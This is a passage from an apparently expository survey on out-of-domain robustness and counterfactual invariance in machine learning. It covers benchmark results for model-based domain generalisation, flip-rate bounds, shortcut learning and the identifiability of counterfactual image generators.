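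Robey and colleagues prove that the optimal value of this practical problem is close to that of the exact one when γ is small, the network is flexible and there are many training images. The bound does not depend on how many hospitals supplied those images or on how unusual the next hospital is. It limits the difference between the optimal values of two training problems, not the error at an unseen hospital.

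### How well it worked, in 2021 and later

The next table gives average accuracy on unseen domains. Ordinary training means minimising the average loss on the pooled training data.

| Benchmark | What differs between domains | Ordinary training | Best other method compared | MBDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | how digit colour relates to the label | 36.7% | 40.7% | 68.5% |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | hospital | 73.3% | 62.1% | 94.8% |
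| FMoW-WILDS (land use in aerial images) | year and region | 51.3% | 51.1% | 52.3% |
| PACS (object recognition) | photo, painting, cartoon or sketch | 83.0% | 83.7% | 85.6% |

On Camelyon17, MBDG gained more than 21 points over ordinary training, and the standard deviation between training runs fell from 9.9 points to 0.4. The gains on FMoW and PACS were much smaller. On PACS, the improvement came largely from sketches (85.2% against 74.8%), while accuracy on paintings fell from 83.2% to 80.6%. Both large gains were on benchmarks where the obvious nuisance is colour, which an image-translation network can change easily.

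Robey and colleagues also found that MBDG's predictions on Camelyon17 changed much less under the learned G than those of two other methods. MBDG was both the most invariant of the three models and the most accurate at the new hospital. This supports the claim that training for invariance helps, but three methods are far too few to show that models can be ranked by a stress-test score.

Later work suggests that a good stain edit matters more than this particular algorithm. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, reached 90.5% on Camelyon17 by randomly jittering stain colours during otherwise ordinary training. They reported the previous best as 75.3%, so they evidently left MBDG out of their comparison.

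Hong (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees*, used the formula that Robey and colleagues had expected to be so hard to find. It's a standard law of light absorption:

$$I = I_0 \exp(-W h),$$

where $I_0$ is the incoming light, W holds the colours of the two dyes and h their concentrations at a given pixel. Hong estimated realistic ranges for W and h from 1,000 training images, then trained on the most damaging stain within those ranges. This revives an idea from Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, the forerunner of MBDG, which trained on worst-case changes in lighting or weather. Hong's method scored 93.9%, against 63.9% for ordinary training. (These are accuracies at the level of slides, so they aren't directly comparable with MBDG's 94.8%.) A method that searched for worst-case changes in hue,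 contrast and sharpness got only 56.4%, which is worse than doing nothing.

Hong also states that each of a new hospital's stain parameters falls within the estimated range with at least 95% confidence. I don't think the argument supports this. It relies on an inequality that applies to new images from the same source as the calibration images. Those came from three hospitals, and images from a fourth are not a random sample from the same source. Results in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022) show how much one unseen hospital can differ from another. CORAL, which aligns a network's internal features across domains, slightly beat ordinary training at the validation hospital, 86.2% to 84.9%. At the test hospital, whose images look more distinctive, CORAL scored 59.5% and ordinary training scored 70.3%.

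MBDG's advantage may also be smaller than it looked in 2021. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists ordinary training with tuned hyperparameters at 90.2% in its *Classification on Camelyon17 (test)*. If that figure used the same test setup, MBDG's gain shrinks from 21 points to under five. Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)* lists MBDG at 93.3%, behind a self-supervised vision transformer at 95.4%.

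The method reappears largely unchanged in Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024). The next chapter covers quantile risk minimisation, which aims for good performance with high probability across domains instead of in the worst one.

### A success that the theory doesn't explain

ColoredMNIST consists of handwritten digits coloured red or green, each with one of two labels. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third. Shape alone can predict the label at most 75% of the time. A model trained in the ordinary way on the first two domains scored 10.0% on the third, which is what a model using only colour would score. A model trained on them with MBDG scored 63.5%.

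Robey and colleagues acknowledge that this dataset violates their assumptions, because the label influences the colour. Take a digit whose shape suggests label 1 and whose colour suggests label 0. In the 90% domain, its chance of having label 1 is

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.1}{0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.9} = 25\%.$$

In the third domain, the same calculation with the colour frequencies swapped gives 96%. So P(Y|X) is anything but stable.

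MBDG worked anyway because the learned G turned red digits green while keeping their shape, so the constraint pushed the classifier to ignore colour. This should help under the changed-association theory, because only the link between colour and label differs between these domains. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that enforcing invariance on single examples can help under a changed association, if the edits change the right attribute.

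It isn't evidence for Proposition 4.3, whose conclusion is false here. A model that uses only colour gets 50% accuracy on randomly recoloured digits but 10% in the third domain, so the stress test would detect the problem but badly underestimate its size.

It also does not show that the method can identify which attribute is a nuisance, because the generator never sees a label. If the task were to name the digit's colour, the same procedure would push the classifier to ignore the colour it needed to name. ColoredMNIST suits the method because colour is both the easiest attribute to change and the one the classifier should ignore.

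Accuracy also depended heavily on how the edits were used in training. When Robey and colleagues used the same generator only to supply extra training images, accuracy in the third domain was 22.5%. When they replaced the adjustable λ with a fixed penalty, it was 27.2%.

### Which shifts each account covers

| | Changed association (Veitch and colleagues) | Transformed inputs (Robey and colleagues) |
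|---|---|---|
| What may vary | the link between label and nuisance attribute, through confounding or selection | the appearance of every input, through G |
| What must stay fixed | label frequencies and the causal graph | the underlying inputs and their labels, and P(Y\|X) under G |
| May the label cause the input? | yes, and the guarantees are strongest when it does | yes, but only through the underlying input |
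| Are several training domains needed? | no, if the nuisance attribute is recorded | no if G is known; in practice yes if G is learned |
| What must be known about unseen domains | that they are causally compatible with the training domain | that G can produce their appearance |

The theory in Robey and colleagues' paper can apply to anti-causal data, in which the label causes the input. The paper's causal diagram has no arrow from the label to the observed image, but the proofs use only the joint distribution of X and Y. For example, the theory allows a tumour to change the shape of the cells that appear in the image. It excludes a separate causal path from the diagnosis to the stain.

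Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner and the patients stay the same. The slides change colour but the diagnoses don't change, which fits the transformation account. Now suppose a laboratory stains suspicious slides darker, so that 80% of tumour slides are dark but only 20% of healthy ones, and later starts choosing which slides to stain dark at random. Stain no longer carries information about the diagnosis, so the same image now has a different chance of showing a tumour. This fits the changed-association account and violates the transformation account. A stress test would use the same edit, dark to light, in both cases. Accuracy on slides edited to match the new scanner can be used directly as the forecast, but for the laboratory the developer also has to know how much the association between stain and diagnosis changed.

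Even Camelyon17 doesn't fit the transformation account cleanly, because the tissue varies between hospitals as well as the stain. Gao and colleagues point out that stain colour correlates with the label in the training data, and that the hospitals treat different patients. Most patients at two of the training hospitals have an earlier stage of breast cancer, while nearly half of those at the third have a later stage, which affects how the tumours look.

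Their analysis also shows why the number of domains matters separately from the number of images. With only three hospitals, the one with the most tumours also has some particular stain, so that stain is correlated with tumours by coincidence. Collecting more slides from the same three hospitals won't remove the correlation.

The shift between wildlife cameras in different regions fits neither theory. Gao and colleagues study a benchmark in which a classifier names the species in photographs from fixed cameras, some in Kenyan savanna and others in Guatemalan forest. Moving from one region to the other changes how common each species is, whereas both theories assume that label frequencies stay fixed. The background is also only partly a nuisance. The exact arrangement of trees is irrelevant, but the habitat helps identify an animal that is blurred or half hidden because some species, such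 as elephants, don't live in Guatemala.

Gao and colleagues pasted each animal only onto backgrounds from cameras that had also recorded its species. This varies the trees but roughly preserves the habitat. Training on those images raised the best score on unseen cameras from 33.3% to 36.5%. A stress test that pasted animals onto arbitrary backgrounds would penalise a model for using habitat sensibly.

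## Robust models that fail the test and fragile models that pass it

Rewriting a horror review as the same person would have written it about a romance is harder than pasting an animal onto another background. Without the rewritten review, nobody can check directly whether a model's prediction would have changed. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out a condition that any counterfactually invariant model must satisfy on ordinary data, where each review exists in only one version. A model can satisfy this condition and still change its predictions on most edits, and even then its accuracy may be stable across domains.

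### What invariance implies for ordinary data

Theorem 3.2 gives an independence that every counterfactually invariant predictor f must satisfy. Which independence it is depends on how the data arose:

- In anti-causal data, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. Among reviews with the same opinion, predictions have the same distribution for every genre.
- In causal-direction data with confounding but no selection, f(X) ⊥ Z. Predictions have the same distribution for every value of the nuisance attribute, whatever the label.
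- In causal-direction data with selection but no confounding, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, provided the association is purely spurious.

The proof is that an invariant predictor f(X) depends only on $X_Z^{\perp}$, the part of the text that Z does not affect, so any independence that the causal graph implies for $X_Z^{\perp}$ also holds for f(X). In film reviews, words like "superb" are related to genre only through the reviewer's opinion, so they are independent of genre among reviews with the same opinion.

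The opinion reader from the first section is right 75% of the time whatever the genre. If 80% of romances and 20% of horror films get positive reviews, it predicts "positive" for 65% of romances and 35% of horror films, so its predictions are related to genre. Among positive reviews, though, it predicts "positive" 75% of the time in both genres, as the theorem requires.

Selection can create a similar pattern in causal-direction data. If a shop displays only product reviews that are helpful or enthusiastic, every unenthusiastic review on display is helpful. Helpful reviews tend to give sizing details, so a model that uses only those details will predict "helpful" more often for unenthusiastic reviews, even though enthusiasm has no effect on its predictions. The difference disappears among equally helpful reviews.

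Veitch and colleagues turn these independences into training penalties. Both use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which looks for the function, within a large class, whose average differs most between two distributions. With a suitable class, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. For a binary label and nuisance attribute, the penalties are

$$\text{marginal} = \text{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z{=}0),\; P(f(X) \mid Z{=}1)\big),$$

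$$\text{conditional} = \sum_{y} \text{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z{=}0, Y{=}y),\; P(f(X) \mid Z{=}1, Y{=}y)\big).$$

Training then minimises the usual loss plus λ times the penalty that matches the causal graph. This requires each review's genre label but no edited reviews.

The wrong penalty can make a good model worse. The marginal penalty would push the opinion reader to close the gap between 65% and 35%, but it could only do so by becoming less accurate. Makar and D'Amour (2022) prove a general version of this in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*. They use the example of a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the nuisance attribute. If the women in the data have pneumonia more often than the men, the best model with stable performance must flag women more often.

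The conditional penalty splits each small training batch by label, which leaves fewer examples to compare at a time. Makar and D'Amour instead weight each example by P(y)P(z)/P(y, z) and then apply a marginal penalty. In the film data, a praised romance gets a weight of 0.25/0.4, or 0.625, and a panned romance gets 0.25/0.1, or 2.5. Genre and rating are unrelated in the weighted data, so the opinion reader predicts "positive" for half the reviews in each genre and incurs no penalty.

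In fairness research, where Z might be sex or race, f(X) ⊥ Z is called *demographic parity* and f(X) ⊥ Z | Y is called *equalized odds*. Counterfactual invariance corresponds to *counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues describe as a counterfactual analogue of demographic parity (*Counterfactual Fairness*, 2017). By Theorem 3.2, the causal graph determines which of the two group conditions counterfactual fairness implies.

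### Ordinary data cannot confirm invariance

A developer who trains with a penalty hopes the converse also holds, so that a model with the right independence will also keep its predictions the same when the inputs are edited. Fawkes and Evans use an example with only a binary Z and a binary output to show how badly this can fail. In a film-review version, suppose a classifier predicts "positive" for exactly half of horror reviews and half of romance reviews, so its output is independent of genre.

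Each review belongs to one of four types, according to what the classifier would predict in each genre: always negative, always positive, positive only as a romance, or positive only as horror. Let λ be the share that is always negative. The observed frequencies then fix the other three shares, but λ itself can be anything from 0 to 0.5:

| λ | Always negative | Always positive | Positive only as a romance | Positive only as horror | Flip rate |
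|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Every row produces the same ordinary data, no matter how much is collected. The share of reviews with an invariant prediction could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Fawkes and Evans conclude that no set of independences bounds how often predictions would flip. Knowing how often the model gives each answer does limit the flip rate, however. If the model predicts "negative" for a share p of the reviews in each genre, their formula allows flip rates from 0 to twice the smaller of p and 1 − p. The maximum is 100% when p is 0.5 and 10% when p is 0.95.

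They also prove that among discrete causal models with the required independences, almost none are exactly invariant. The share of invariant cases is a polynomial in the model's probabilities, and a non-constant polynomial equals 1 only at exceptional points. The same kind of argument shows that invariant functions almost always use only variables Z does not affect, as stated in the section on guarantees. These results rule out a flip rate of exactly zero, but not a rate of 0.1%.

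Models in which every output flips while the averages stay level may sound contrived, but negation works this way. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, describes a toy grammar that combines "was" or "wasn't" with adjectives such as "delicious" or "disappointing". If half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain "wasn't", the word alone carries no information about sentiment, yet adding or removing it reverses the sentiment every time. A perfect classifier's predictions would be independent of negation and would flip on 100% of edits to it. (Here they should flip, since negation isn't a nuisance.)

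Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, gives an example with continuous scores. Suppose a college admits every applicant whose test score is above the average for their sex. If scores are normally distributed, half of each sex gets in, so demographic parity holds. Whether a particular woman would have got in as a man depends on the correlation ρ between her actual score and the score she would have had as a man. Nobody observes both scores, so ρ cannot be estimated from data. If ρ is 1, changing each applicant's sex would change no decisions. If ρ is 0.5, it would change a third of them, and if ρ is 0, half.

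Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) claimed in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that a trivial modification makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. In response, Silva traces the error to treating a mathematical construct as a real hidden cause.

The converse does hold under an extra assumption. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, assume *faithfulness*, meaning that no causal effects cancel out exactly. They then prove, for example, that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equalized odds when the association comes from selection on the label. For a model trained in the ordinary way, exact cancellation would be a strange coincidence, so the assumption is reasonable. But a penalty rewards the model for making effects cancel. Silva says that enforcing demographic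 parity on a linear predictor is akin to creating an unfaithful distribution. The assumption is therefore least safe for models trained with the penalties, which are the models whose developers most need it. (Such training can still reduce flips in practice, as later experiments show.)

Independence does guarantee a weaker property, invariance of the *distribution* of predictions. Fawkes and Evans prove that the two are equivalent given a set of variables that accounts for all confounding. Changing the genre of every review might then alter many individual predictions but would leave the proportions the same. The proportions are what matter for forecasting accuracy under a changed association.

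### Accuracy can be stable when predictions are not

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* states its stability result for counterfactually invariant predictors, but the proof uses only f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. For a prediction ŷ,

$$P(f(X)=\hat{y}) = \sum_y \sum_z P(\hat{y} \mid y, z)\,P(y \mid z)\,P(z) = \sum_y P(\hat{y} \mid y) \sum_z P(y \mid z)\,P(z) = \sum_y P(\hat{y} \mid y)\,P(y).$$

The second step uses independence to remove z from the first factor. The final expression doesn't contain P(Y|Z), the link between label and nuisance attribute. Expected loss depends only on how often each prediction occurs with each true label, which is P(ŷ|y)P(y), so it doesn't change either.

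As with the flip-rate bound, the label frequencies and the way people write for each combination of opinion and genre must stay fixed. But the proof doesn't involve comparing two versions of the same review.

Makar and D'Amour prove the same result by splitting the expected loss by genre and label. If the average loss for each label is the same in both genres, the genre mix doesn't affect the total, even if the predictions have different distributions. Equal average losses are also necessary for this if the genre mix can change separately within each label. The "stomach-turning" classifier does not meet this condition, and kept its 70% accuracy only because its drop in accuracy on positive reviews cancelled its rise on negative ones. If the share of romances falls from 70% to 30% among positive reviews alone, its accuracy drops to 62%.

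A model's accuracy can stay the same across domains even when many of its predictions change. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on reviews of both romances and horror films, for positive and negative reviews alike, but makes its mistakes on different reviews. It might misread sarcasm about romances and understatement about horror films.

| How the model does on a review | Share of reviews |
|---|---|
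| Right in both genres | 60% |
| Right only if the film is a romance | 20% |
| Right only if the film is a horror film | 20% |
| Wrong in both genres | 0% |

Changing the genre flips 40% of the model's predictions, but the model is right on 80% of reviews whatever the mix of genres. If the share of reviews whose genre matches the rating falls from 70% to 30%, accuracy stays the same, although the earlier flip-rate bound allows a change of up to 16 points.

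The flip rate would be 0% if the mistakes in the two genres fell on the same reviews, and 32% if they were unrelated. All three models have the same accuracy in every domain of this kind, so ranking them by flip rate does not predict which will be most robust.

The example also has the highest flip rate possible at this level of accuracy. A prediction that is right in both genres cannot flip, so the flip rate is at most the sum of the two error rates, here 20% + 20% = 40%. For a model that is 98% accurate in both genres, the flip rate is at most 4%. Developers can use this bound to check their edits. If a model is 98% accurate for each label in each genre on held-out anti-causal data, but edited reviews flip 15% of its predictions, the edited reviews must differ from the ones people would have written.

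Developers can also aim for stable accuracy without edited examples. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, study training on data rebalanced so that the label and the nuisance attribute are unrelated. They prove that the best model for the balanced data has stable and optimal expected loss if $X_Z^{\perp}$ contains all the information that the balanced text provides about the label and is independent of Z given Y.

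### A model can pass on genre and fail on spelling

A stress test covers only the attributes that someone thought to edit. Suppose British reviewers wrote most of the positive reviews in the training data and American reviewers most of the negative ones, so that spelling also predicts the rating. A classifier that used only spelling would have a flip rate of zero under edits that changed genre and left spelling alone, but its accuracy would fall sharply on a website where the association was reversed.

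Training a model to pass the genre test can make this problem worse. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a classifier that combines one legitimate cue with several shortcuts, all independent given the label. If a cue matches the label with probability ρ, ordinary logistic regression gives it a weight of ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)). Training on edits that randomise one shortcut reduces its weight to zero but leaves the other weights unchanged.

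In the film example, this rule gives opinion words a weight of 1.39, as they match the rating in 80% of training reviews. Genre matches in 75% and gets 1.10, and spelling matches in 90% and gets 2.20. On the new website, spelling matches the rating in only 10% of reviews, while the other two cues are as reliable as before.

| | Ordinary training | Training with genre edits |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate under genre edits, on the original website | 26% | 0% |
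| Accuracy on the original website | 91.5% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the new website | 63.5% | 10% |

Before the genre edits, any two cues that agreed could override the third, so opinion words and genre together could override misleading spelling. Once genre has no weight, spelling always outweighs opinion words, and the model's predictions depend only on spelling. The genre test therefore ranks the two models in the wrong order. Checking f(X) ⊥ Z | Y wouldn't have helped, since spelling is unrelated to genre among reviews with the same rating. The stability result still holds, but it assumes that people with a given opinion of a given genre write the same way everywhere, and on the new website they don't.

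Editing the spelling instead would have made opinion words outweigh genre, and accuracy would have been 80% on both websites. Alavi proves that a developer doesn't have to cover every shortcut, as long as the legitimate cue outweighs all the uncovered ones combined. In this model, covering another shortcut never reduces accuracy on the worst combination of misleading cues, though it can reduce accuracy on other combinations.

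Image experiments show that training with edited examples can both help and harm robustness. Alavi pasted photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds and added a watermark that also predicted the label. Training with edited backgrounds reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised it from 66.5% to 93.4% on the worst group, so the edits were well worth using. The harm was much greater in a test on pictures of cats and dogs with eight planted shortcuts. Training with edits to four of them reduced accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

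The cat and dog experiment also showed that a model can pass a test on an attribute it uses. With eight redundant shortcuts, changing one rarely changed the predicted label, because the other seven outweighed it. A search based on how often the label flipped found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while a search based on changes in the model's score found all eight. Stress tests should therefore record how far the score moves as well as whether the label flips.

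Recording scores doesn't help with attributes that nobody edits. Alavi notes that ordinary data isn't enough to identify the stable cue either, because two causal models can fit the same inputs and labels but differ in which cue is stable.

### Which inferences hold

Ordinary data can refute invariance but can't confirm it. Suppose a model is right on 90% of positive romance reviews and 70% of positive horror reviews. If the data are anti-causal, its flip rate among positive reviews must be at least 20%, and a developer can work this out without editing any reviews.

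| Inference | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| From invariance to f(X) ⊥ Z \| Y | Yes for anti-causal data. For causal-direction data, yes if the association is purely spurious and comes from selection alone. |
| From invariance to f(X) ⊥ Z | Yes for causal-direction data without selection. |
| From either independence to invariance | Only with an assumption such as faithfulness, which training with a penalty undermines. |
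| From f(X) ⊥ Z \| Y to stable expected loss when P(Y\|Z) changes | Yes, if P(Y) and P(X\|Y, Z) stay fixed. |
| From f(X) ⊥ Z to stable expected loss | Not in general. The classifier for camera and sock reviews satisfied it and still lost accuracy. |
| From a high flip rate to a change in accuracy | No. The 80% accurate model flips on 40% of reviews and its accuracy stays the same. |
| From a zero flip rate for Z to stable accuracy when another attribute's association changes | No. The spelling reader never flips under genre edits, and its accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. |

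## Whether generated counterfactuals are valid test cases

The flip-rate results so far assume that the edited input is the true counterfactual, X(z). In practice, a patient has an X-ray from only one scanner. A person, a rule or a generative model has to produce the version from the other scanner, and any of these can get it wrong.

### Three steps and one equation

A generator built on a structural causal model makes a counterfactual in three steps, as De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, describe:

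1. **Abduction.** Infer the noise terms from the observed example and its attributes.
2. **Action.** Set the nuisance attribute to its new value.
3. **Prediction.** Put the inferred noise and the new attribute into the equations and compute the new input.

Their appendix has a one-equation example, which works well as a story about X-rays. Let X be an image's brightness, Z the scanner (0 or 1) and N everything else that affects brightness, including disease. N is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and

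$$X = Z + N.$$

Suppose an X-ray from scanner 0 has brightness 0.8. Abduction gives N = 0.8, action sets Z = 1, and prediction gives 1.8.

For real images, neural networks replace the equation. An encoder compresses the image and its attributes into a code that stands in for the noise, and a decoder produces an image from the code and the new scanner label. Stammel and colleagues used a generator of this kind for their medical images. The decoder has to make up any details about the patient that are missing from the code.

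### Two models that fit the same data

Another model sets X = N on scanner 0 and X = 2 − N on scanner 1. Both models spread brightness evenly from 0 to 1 on scanner 0 and from 1 to 2 on scanner 1, so no number of X-rays can distinguish them. But this model turns a brightness of 0.8 on scanner 0 into 1.2 on scanner 1, which differs from the first model's answer. The counterfactual is therefore not *identifiable*, because that would require every model that fits the observed data to give the same answer.

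The two models can give opposite results in a stress test. Suppose pneumonia makes an X-ray brighter, and a classifier flags the brighter half of the images from each scanner. The classifier's flip rate is 0% if the first model generates the edited images and 100% if the rival model does.

Models can infer different noise values and still produce the same counterfactual. A third model, X = Z + 1 − N, infers a noise value of 0.2 instead of 0.8 but still gives 1.8. The counterfactual depends on whether the model preserves the image's brightness rank. The first and third models keep the image at the 80th percentile, while the rival moves it to the 20th.

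### Restrictions that give a single answer

When the input is a single number, it's enough to require that the equation's output either rises with the noise on every scanner or falls with it on every scanner. The counterfactual then has the same percentile on the new scanner as the original had on the old one. The requirement rules out the rival equation, whose output rises with the noise on one scanner and falls on the other.

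An image has thousands of dimensions and no obvious percentile. Requiring the mechanism to be invertible doesn't help much, because if the noise distribution is symmetric, rotating the noise for only one scanner changes the counterfactuals but still fits the data. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues instead require an *optimal transport* map, which matches noise to images from a given scanner so that the average squared distance between them is as small as possible. This map is unique if the noise distribution is fixed, there is no hidden confounding and some smoothness conditions hold.

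One test of counterfactual generators used points on ellipses, where the true counterfactuals are known. Given one point, the generator must predict where it would have been at another angle on the same ellipse. An earlier invertible generator had an average error of 607%, while a flow model (a network that gradually transforms noise into data) with a transport restriction had an average error of 0.76%. An ordinary flow model without the restriction had an error of only 2.3%, so most of the improvement can't be due to the theory behind the restriction.

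A unique counterfactual may still be wrong. Braun, Daoud and Peña (2026), in *Symmetries of Counterfactuals*, point out that different restrictions give different counterfactuals, and show that the optimal-transport answer generally depends on the researcher's choice of noise distribution. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues chose theirs partly for convenience.

Braun and colleagues address this problem by using covariates, such as a patient's age, that are related to the noise but don't affect the outcome directly. In the X-ray example, the diagnosis can be such a covariate. If patients with pneumonia have the brighter images on both scanners, the rival model must be wrong, since it predicts that they have the dimmer images on scanner 1. In general, the researcher uses the assumed mechanism to infer the noise behind each outcome. If the mechanism fits the data, the inferred noise is independent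 of the treatment (here, the scanner) among people with the same covariates.

On data from an HIV trial, this test decisively rejected a map that reversed outcomes, but it could not distinguish between optimal transport and the other popular restriction, which puts the dimensions in a fixed order. One condition guarantees a unique answer, but it requires one more sufficiently different covariate group than the outcome has dimensions. For a greyscale image of 192 × 192 pixels, that's 36,865 groups. Although the condition isn't necessary, I doubt anyone will identify image counterfactuals this way soon.

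*Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (Tan, Chen and Du, 2026) tries to allow mechanisms that rise in one context and fall in another, as when the same nudge pushes an object in opposite directions depending on the point of contact. It requires that, for any two models that fit the data, the mapping between their noise terms be the same in every context. This comes close to assuming what it sets out to prove. When the noise is continuous and independent, reversing its ranks in one context alone always produces another model that fits the data, so the condition holds only if something else has already excluded such models.

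All of this assumes the causal graph is known. *CAFE* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers models in which noise is added to a function of the causes. If the graph is known, the counterfactual is unique under some regularity conditions, but different graphs can fit the same data and give different counterfactuals. The system outputs a distribution over the possible answers instead of choosing one graph. A stress test could likewise report a range of flip rates, which would reflect uncertainty about the graph better than a single figure.

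### Accuracy needs less than the flip rate does

Suppose patients have pneumonia exactly when N is above 0.5, and a generator reverses the order of brightness within each diagnosis, so it turns 0.8 into 1.7 instead of 1.8. Nearly every edited image is wrong, but for each diagnosis the edited images have the same distribution as real images from scanner 1.

Accuracy depends only on that distribution. Take a classifier that flags the brightest 20% of images on each scanner. Its accuracy is 70% on both scanners and on the generated images. Its true flip rate is 0%, but its flip rate measured on the generated images is 40%.

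So a generator can be good enough to forecast accuracy and still be useless for measuring flip rates. To forecast accuracy, the edited images only need the right distribution for each label, which a developer can check directly with some labelled images from the new scanner. Measuring flip rates also depends on whether each edited image is the right counterpart for its patient, and nobody can check that directly.

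### Checks that need no true counterfactuals

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, derive three checks from properties that counterfactuals have in every causal model:

- **Composition:** if you set an attribute to the value it already has, the image should not change.
- **Reversibility:** if you change an attribute and change it back, you should recover the original image. (This assumes that the true mechanism is invertible.)
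- **Effectiveness:** after you set an attribute, the image should show the new value. Usually a separate classifier judges this.

A generator has to do well on all three. On coloured handwritten digits, a function that returned every image unchanged had perfect composition and reversibility, but it produced the requested new digit only 10.5% of the time. A generator with its encoder removed produced the requested digit 97.1% of the time, but its images were largely unrelated to the originals.

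The two aims also conflict within a single generator. Monteiro and colleagues varied how many of a face generator's 42 latent variables they inferred from the original photograph. When they inferred all 42, the generator stayed close to the original but often failed to add or remove a smile. When they inferred only 8, the F1 score for smiling (1 is perfect) rose from 0.85 to 0.93, but the composition error also rose, from 3.7 to 20.9.

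Side effects are a bigger worry for stress testing. When each digit in the training data had its own typical colour, one generator tended to change the colour as well when used to change the digit. Its colour error was 14.2 points, compared with 1.5 when digit and colour were unrelated in training. It still produced the right digit 94.7% of the time, so a check on the digit alone would have missed the problem. Giving 1% of the training digits a random colour and resampling the data to balance digits and colours reduced the colour error to 3.1 points.

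Developers most want a stress test when the nuisance attribute and the label are strongly associated, which is also when a generator is most likely to confuse the two. The same association can reduce the accuracy of the classifier used to measure effectiveness. A classifier trained on the confounded digits classified 90.7% of them correctly, compared with 99.2% for one trained on unconfounded digits, although the difference barely changed the ranking of the generators.

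Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, compared three families of generator on digits, faces and brain scans. They dropped reversibility, because some edits can't be undone, and added *realism* and *minimality*, which means changing no more than the edit requires. The hierarchical variational autoencoder, which stores its code at several levels of detail, did best on most measures. (Later work such as *Causal-Adapter* (2025), which adapts text-to-image models, follows the benchmark's settings.)

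Even the best-performing method had serious weaknesses. On faces, its edits at first did not reflect the requested attribute, and Melistas and colleagues had to retrain it using feedback from attribute classifiers. Even then, its F1 score was only 0.44 for edits to beards and 0.61 for edits to baldness. But in a brain-scan example that called for smaller ventricles (the brain's fluid-filled cavities), it shrank them correctly, while an ordinary variational autoencoder left them unchanged and a generative adversarial network enlarged them.

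### What a perfect score leaves open

The rival scanner model passes all three of Monteiro and colleagues' checks perfectly. Setting the scanner to its existing value leaves a brightness of 0.8 unchanged. Changing the scanner raises the brightness to 1.2, and changing it back returns it to 0.8. Only scanner 1 produces a brightness of 1.2. Passing the checks shows that a generator's output is the counterfactual of *some* causal model, which need not be the true one.

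The ellipse experiment shows that this can happen. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues trained a version of their generator that wrongly let the noise depend on the angle. Its composition error was 0.063, compared with 0.032 for the correct version, and its reversibility error was 0.35, compared with 0.06. They describe the flawed version's scores as reasonable, but its counterfactuals were off by 47% on average.

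In another test they used *guidance*, a common technique that strengthens the requested attribute. As they increased it, the average error rose from 0.8% to 9.8%, while composition did not change. Composition is measured without changing any attribute value, so it can't detect an exaggerated edit.

I would therefore not use these checks to certify good generators, but they are quite useful for rejecting bad ones. When an earlier chest X-ray generator was set to change only the disease, a classifier's AUC for predicting the patient's race from the image shifted by 16 points on a 100-point scale. With De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues' generator, it shifted by 0.6 points.

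### Guessing the likeliest context

*Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) describes a *context-guessing machine*, which picks the most likely value of the nuisance attribute and ignores the alternatives. People and language models could make this error as easily as image generators, since an editor has to decide what a text means before changing it.

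Their example is again a product-review classifier, with helpfulness as the label and sentiment as the nuisance attribute. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward and one in ten is sarcastic. Half of each group like the product.

| Reviewer | Tone if they like the product | Tone if they dislike it |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward (90%) | positive | negative |
| Sarcastic (10%) | neutral | positive |

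Given a positive review, the editor guesses that the writer liked the product and rewrites the review in a negative tone. This is right for nine reviews out of ten. The tenth came from a sarcastic reviewer who disliked the product and would have sounded neutral if they had liked it. A model trained on these edits learns to treat positive and negative tones alike, but might still treat a neutral tone differently.

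Mouli and colleagues prove that the invariance these edits impose is never stronger than true counterfactual invariance and is sometimes weaker. But their review example works only if the training data contain no neutral reviews. Otherwise, the editor correctly infers that the writers of neutral reviews are sarcastic and rewrites those reviews in a positive tone, which links all three tones.

A stress test can underestimate how often a classifier's predictions flip. Suppose a classifier calls every review with good content helpful unless its tone is neutral. Changing the sentiment behind each of those reviews would flip the prediction for every sarcastic reviewer, so the true flip rate on those reviews is 10%. The context-guessing editor finds the flips that start from a neutral review but misses those that should end in one, so the measured flip rate is only 5%.

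Mouli and colleagues suggest giving human editors several likely contexts, or sampling contexts in proportion to their probability. In this example, a recorded star rating would also solve the problem, because a glowing review with one star is probably sarcastic.

### False alarms and false reassurance

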